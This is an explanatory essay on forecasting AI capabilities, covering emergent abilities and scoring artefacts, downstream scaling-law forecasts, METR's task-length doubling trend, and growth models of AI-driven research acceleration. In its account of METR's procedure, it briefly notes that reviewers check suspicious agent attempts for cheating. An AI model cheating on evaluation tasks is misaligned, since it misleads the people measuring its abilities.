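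The weak hypothesis would be easy to refute if the loss stopped falling as compute grew. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting on its own, since few people would care about the loss if it had nothing to do with ability. Their version also sets no lower limit on the loss, so a fairer test would use a formula that does, over a stated range of compute.

They argue that the strong hypothesis can't be refuted as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If a larger model gains no new abilities, a supporter can always say that the next one will.

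They recommend registering exact predictions in advance. A test could clearly refute a forecast that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will solve at least 60% of a given set of problems. But if the forecast came true, the ability would have been predictable, contrary to the strong hypothesis. The claim that new abilities will appear therefore needs a different test from the claim that nobody can foresee them.

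To test whether new abilities appear, a researcher could list 50 tasks on which the best current model does no better than chance, and predict that a model with 100 times the compute will score well above chance on at least ten of them. This prediction could be proved wrong even though it doesn't specify which ten. The claim that new abilities are unpredictable can be refuted for a particular ability by correctly forecasting that ability from small models. A failed forecast would not confirm the claim, because a better method might have succeeded.

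All such forecasts predict test scores, and a score may not measure the ability the test is named after. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which suggests the tests measure something in common. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that nobody has shown this for language models, so an IQ of 150 may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

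The strong hypothesis drew on results that Wei, Tay and colleagues collected in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, scores stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose steeply. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

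| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

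GPT-3 did no better than chance at the last ability, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the limit. They proposed a model that reads text in both directions, but PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale without that change.

Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds are not fixed, since better training data might lower them. They also noted that the scoring could hide progress, because on six of the tasks the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while their scores stayed close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label.

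### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the point about scoring into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Errors compound, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so if each of L tokens is right with independent probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The table shows the result for 20 tokens.

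| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | almost none |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% | almost none |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with few questions makes the jump look sharper because weaker models often score exactly zero on it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but they found that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as it would if errors were independent.

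Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answer is a single letter. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and its strongest rival 0.26, it scores 0 on that question. Moving 0.02 of probability from the rival to the right option raises the score to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the original scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in small image classifiers by giving credit only when a classifier got several images in a row right. Accuracy on single images improved smoothly.

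In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share would be less striking if most of the tests used those rules.

The jump matters even though it depends on the choice of metric. Someone who asks a model for a 20-digit account number needs all 20 digits, so the steep curve describes the model's usefulness better than the smooth one does. But the finding undermines the claim that the rise is unpredictable, because a researcher can measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it, and calculate when whole answers will start to be correct.

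Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that real jumps can occur, and other papers describe possible examples. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some discontinuities remain under continuous metrics. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups with very different scores. The average across runs can then rise gradually even though individual runs jump.

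### How often simple fits fail

A smooth measure is useful for forecasting only if it predicts the score people care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier experiments and found that scores followed a straight line, after a standard transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or jumped.

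Other experimental choices also affected the results. Models trained on one collection of web text seemed to learn a question-answering task faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

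The 39% figure depends on human judgement. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, a researcher's web page, asks whether reasonable people would agree on which charts are "predictable". The figure also measures how often one shape fits, and some of the other tasks followed an S-shaped curve that a different formula might predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may help.

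Loss and ability are much more closely related when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work on small-scale experiments relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes, architectures or tokenizers differ. A developer can therefore compare two designs by their loss alone, but can't use this finding to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

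### Better forecasts from existing models

One way to fill that gap is to use models that others have already trained to learn how loss relates to scores, as the Marin project did for Delphi. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, accuracy stays near chance in models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations, even while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. The team therefore extrapolated those probabilities from its own small models, then converted them into test scores using a curve fitted to outside models.

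Other methods don't use the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one that takes the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, finds a few underlying dimensions along which they vary, and uses these to predict performance on more complex tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) draws on about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, and tests its predictions on later generations of models. A weakness of all such data is that models with similar training budgets can score very differently, because developers train models further after the initial training on text, and this can change scores substantially with little compute.

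In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a neural network. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks, and then gave it the first 20% of new runs. Its predictions for the rest of each run were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the curves used the true future loss. The network also predicted well for a model that was not a pure transformer and for tasks that were not in its training data.

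Scores on these tasks don't vary much, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On one test of social reasoning, always predicting the average score gives an error of only 2.4 points, while the network's error was 0.8. All 66 tasks involve choosing among given answers, so the result may not apply to tasks where the model has to write its own answer.

An average over many tasks is also easier to predict than a single score, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used separate fits for 17 tasks to predict a combined score of 0.384 for a larger model left out of the fits. The model scored 0.387.

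### Giving small models part of the answer

A larger model's score is hardest to predict on a test where every small model scores close to zero, because many different curves fit those scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) made such tests easier by degrees, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. Scores rose smoothly as the help increased, and more help had much the same effect as more compute.

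Suppose revealing another tenth of the solution raises the small models' scores as much as quadrupling their compute. A small model that sees half the solution should then score about as well as an unaided model with 4⁵, or 1,024, times the compute. The researchers fitted one S-shaped formula to the scores from all combinations of model and help, then set the help to zero to forecast the larger models' scores.

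The researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of the largest one, which was trained with 1,000 times as much compute. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the largest model solved 25.9%, and their forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same small models missed by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12. Across five families of models and three tests, their method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary fit's worst forecast, based on two small models, was close to 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

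The researchers tested their method on held-out results rather than future ones because the large models already existed. Delphi was the only series trained with a single recipe to study scale. Its forecasts also depended on training several models at most sizes, since using one model per size raised the average error from 3.3 points to 10.2. In the version without a stronger model, one way of revealing the solution gave forecasts that were too low over long distances, the other gave forecasts that were too high, and only their average was accurate.

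### What makes a score predictable

Forecasts work best when the small models already score above chance, or when help or a finer measure can reveal their progress. They also work better when the models share a training recipe and the test has enough questions to detect small gains. Progress is harder to see when a test requires long answers and gives no partial credit.

A model's score can stay the same even when it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. Suppose that probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35 while the probability of one wrong option rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The model still chooses the wrong option. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* therefore argues that accurate predictions must account for the probabilities of wrong answers as well as right ones.

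If models share a training recipe and a test has worked solutions, researchers can often use small models to predict, to within roughly five points, the score of a model with up to about 1,000 times as much compute. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than either scaling hypothesis and doesn't cover abilities for which nobody has written a test.

Researchers could check this claim by training a new series of models. Before training one with 1,000 times the compute of the small ones, they would name 20 tests on which the small models score near zero and register forecasts of the larger model's scores. If the median error exceeded ten points, or if the forecasts were no better than an ordinary fit to the small models' scores, the claim would be false.

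## The doubling trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's best-known chart plots the length of tasks AI can complete against the date. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length doubled about every seven months, and in November 2026 it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. By contrast, a forecast of a test score from compute doesn't predict when a model with that much compute will exist.

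### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. When an AI agent completes a two-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

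The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
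3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a b of about 0.58, which means that the odds of success fall by a third whenever the task length doubles.

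| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Because the curve is so shallow, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes the horizon about 11 times shorter. On tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on each task.

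### From seven months to 3.6

A doubling every seven months is about 3.3-fold growth a year. (The exact figure was 196 days, or about six and a half months, which gives 3.6-fold.) In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the doubling time over three periods. The figures in brackets show growth per year.

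| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR didn't retest the earliest models, such as GPT-2, and reused their old estimates.

In the update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months across old and new tasks. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years, compared with 11-fold in two years at the original rate. But this doubling time, about 110 days, is almost exactly what the original tasks had already given for models released since 2024.

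### New tasks or faster progress

The table shows the separate effects of starting the trend later and changing the tasks. Lower rows start the trend later on the same tasks, while the columns differ mainly in their tasks.

Changing the tasks alone can change the measured doubling time. On the original tasks, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, a doubling every 6.2 months. On the revised tasks, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. The 2023 estimates for the two sets of tasks also have overlapping confidence intervals, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days.

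The change in tasks can't explain the whole speed-up, since growth was also faster from 2024 on the original tasks. A researcher who picks the starting year after looking at the chart can find a speed-up by chance, so models released later are a better test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. A doubling every seven months would have brought the leading model to about 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a lower confidence bound of 5.3 hours.

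The seven-month doubling time still holds for 2019 to early 2025, but it was too slow as a forecast. METR had not stated any limit on the trend that would have excluded 2026, so anyone who used it to predict that year's models made a prediction that failed.

The faster trend is a new regime only if it has a cause that began at about the right time. The spread of reasoning models is a good candidate. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. If reasoning models are the cause, the faster trend might not extend to other work. Another candidate is AI's own contribution to research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI's contribution accounts for most of a very roughly twofold speed-up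 at Anthropic.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

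The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out the following month. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a very wide interval. That estimate was already above her 20th percentile, with more than seven months left in the year.

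Cotra had considered faster growth but gave it little weight. The 109-day doubling time, from the same five-hour starting point, would have given roughly 65 hours by the end of December. The choice between two periods of the same data therefore changed the forecast by a factor of three, more than the gap between her 20th and 80th percentiles.

### Too few hard tasks

Only tasks that a model fails can set an upper limit on its time horizon. METR's set included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, so the confidence interval for its horizon extended to 66 hours, about 12 times the lower bound. After a year, doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon only three times as long as doubling every seven months, so one measurement this imprecise can't distinguish the two rates.

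In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours from the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which gives the faster trend firmer support than Opus 4.6 alone could.

The human times are also uncertain. METR measured how long people took on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the testers were a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

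This problem affects estimates of the horizon more than estimates of its growth rate. If every human time is too short by half, every horizon is too, and the line on a logarithmic chart is too low but has the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the typical difference between testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

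If METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated slope would be too shallow. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, but the people who timed the one-hour tasks would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. The true rise would then be five doublings, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the estimate. METR hasn't published the data needed to check for this bias.

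### Straight lines, bends and finite dates

METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it provides little evidence about the shape of the trend since then. METR also rejects a logistic curve as a model of how horizons grow over time, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. A logistic curve looks like an exponential before it slows, and small changes in the data can move its ceiling enormously.

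Even a small departure from a constant doubling time matters within a few years. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes, starting with a doubling that takes 3.6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 8 | 41 | 155 |
| The same time | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |
| 10% less than the one before | 14 | about 1,400 | no finite value |

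After one year the highest figure is less than twice the lowest, a difference well within the uncertainty for a single model such as Opus 4.6. After two years the gap is more than 30-fold. Testing whether growth is exponential, rather than faster or slower, therefore requires tasks long enough to measure the models of 2027 and 2028.

Measuring task length in hours of one person's work may itself change the shape of the trend. Cotra points out that a month-long software project is easy to divide among several people, while debugging a single failing test is not. A very long project may be little harder than the week-long pieces that make it up. METR already avoids counting 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, but most real projects fall somewhere between that and a task that can't be divided. If AI agents learn to divide such projects and coordinate the pieces, their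 horizon in hours of one person's work could rise sharply without a matching rise in the difficulty of what each agent can do. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the time a large team would need instead. The two measures were nearly the same for the tasks METR had used until then, which ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with company data on how often AI agents complete researchers' actual tasks. In the company data, agents reached 80% success on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark implied horizons of about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).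 Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rather than measuring these companies' models directly. The extrapolation used the rule that a five-point rise in the index had accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview, which is still about 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the models are different.

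The two sets of times also come from different kinds of people. METR's testers see each task for the first time, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A researcher who knows the project may need far less time for the same work, and Naam cites an estimate that the difference could be up to tenfold. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about fourfold and threefold.

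The standard for success also differs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program checks the results, while a company's researchers need code that fits into a larger system and that a colleague will accept. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the required success rate. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The other rows come from a logistic curve drawn through the midpoints of those two estimates' ranges on a logarithmic scale.

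| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far below both ranges. But it suggests that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore hold for work at OpenAI that has to be reliable, but not for all work there. On METR's tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

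The company data have their own selection problem. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The success rate will understate progress if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstate it if they learn to avoid hopeless requests. The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

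This counts heavily against the premise that an agent with a nine-hour horizon on the benchmark can reliably take over nine hours of a researcher's work, but it doesn't refute METR's doubling time for METR's tasks.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that call for more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one task designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff rated as clearly useful, and in another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

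Some OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness, according to Infobae, saying that agents still lack taste in research and produce low-quality work that people have to review closely before scaling it up. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all the central ideas and models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

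According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. The accounts of OpenAI's researchers can't be used to calculate a doubling time for judgement. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

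## Growth models of recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The formal proofs against self-improvement don't settle whether Good was right, because they have little bearing on machines that can run experiments. Economists study the question with growth models, comparing how much each advance speeds up research with how much harder it makes the next one.

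### When progress speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or more than nine doublings. In the growth model,

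growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors β has been clearly positive, so steady progress has required more and more research.

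Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of one year for A. Each later doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before if λ is 0.7, and 0.81 times as long if λ is 1.3.

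| Doubling | A afterwards | Duration if λ = 0.7 | Duration if λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 4 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 5th | 32 | 2.3 years | 5 months |
| 10th | 1,024 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 20th | about a million | 52 years | 1 week |

In the last column the durations shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 5.3 years, when A becomes infinite. No real software can reach that point. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast on that chip, and a doubling that requires a month-long training run can't happen in a week. A becomes infinite in the model because λ and β stay constant forever and effort keeps pace with A, and at least one of these assumptions has to fail before then. An r above 1 therefore implies that progress will accelerate for a while, but the formula can't show when the acceleration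 will end.

Cunningham and colleagues call this speeding up "self-sustaining acceleration" if it happens without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for research without people. AI companies already have the first kind, but this does not show whether r is above 1.

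### Estimates on both sides of 1

Researchers can estimate r from past growth. If A has grown at a steady rate, the gain from extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures for a rough calculation. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so staff growth gets a weight of one third and chip growth two thirds. With these weights, research effort grew about threefold a year. The table shows the logarithm of each estimate of algorithmic progress divided by the logarithm of three.

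| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The answer depends almost entirely on which estimate of progress is used. The effort figure is also weak, because the staff counts include people who do no research and the chip count includes chips that serve customers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes into running AI researchers, or how fast it has grown. The first two rows, which come from the same study, also raise the possibility that better algorithms help large models more than small ones, in which case a single number A can't fully describe software progress.

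### The strength of the whole loop

Even a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to tell whether progress accelerates by itself, because research effort may not rise in proportion to A. More efficient algorithms have to produce a more capable model, and that model has to contribute more research. The general condition therefore multiplies r by two factors: the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%, and the percentage by which effective research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the product, the strength of the loop, exceeds 1.

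Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop reaches the threshold if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. This implies that the loop's strength is about 0.6. They find plenty of evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold later. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft.

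A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.5, each unit of growth from new staff and chips leads to another half unit through the loop, then a quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units, so the growth rate eventually doubles and stays there. At a strength of 0.6, the growth rate would eventually be 2.5 times as high. At a strength of 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

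*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a reproduction number, like the number of people one patient infects in an epidemic. It measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. The number can exceed 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if staff and chips grow quickly enough.

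In a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here, enough to raise the growth rate by 11% to 25%. Cunningham and colleagues' loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point and to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the results, but doubts that this will cause a runaway increase in general ability without a major conceptual breakthrough.

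### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If the company had added a million automated researchers that year, they would have had to share the same chips.

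How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases but compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
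| 10,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort, and any acceleration soon stops. A shortage of chips slows the process but does not cap it if the elasticity is 2. Many simple models use an elasticity of 1, which Whitfill describes as just an example.

In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. If companies buy many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, the two are good substitutes. The result depended on the equation they chose to represent research. Labour and compute looked like substitutes when the equation counted all research compute equally, but like complements, each of little use without the other, when it measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those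 models have grown so quickly that a much larger compute budget may not allow any more experiments of that size. In the 2026 economics paper, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call these findings inconclusive.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether small experiments are good enough. The Delphi forecast, which was accurate over a 300-fold increase in compute, suggests that they sometimes are. But they can also mislead, as when results from small models distorted Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size. A more capable AI researcher might also design experiments that yield more information per chip, an effect that can't be measured with data from human researchers.

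Other inputs could run short too. People may still have to choose which ideas are worth testing, and good training data may become scarce. AI may improve some parts of the work much faster than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can make 100 times cheaper, and the other half from one it can't improve. Total cost falls by about half, and further progress then depends on the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

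A company can relieve some shortages by earning more. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make models better still. This loop already operates, but building data centres takes longer than changing code. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham conclude that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

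### What AI contributes to AI research

Whitfill and Cunningham are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. Companies have published several relevant measurements. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

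METR's Thomas Kwa argues that the figure still implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) concludes from several standard economic models that coding agents have more than doubled an individual researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one simple case, output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code doubles output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful, since METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests on a popular benchmark.

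Employees' own estimates are higher still. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. If the answers were accurate, they would be good evidence of a bottleneck, since Anthropic's models have not been improving nearly 12 times as fast as before.

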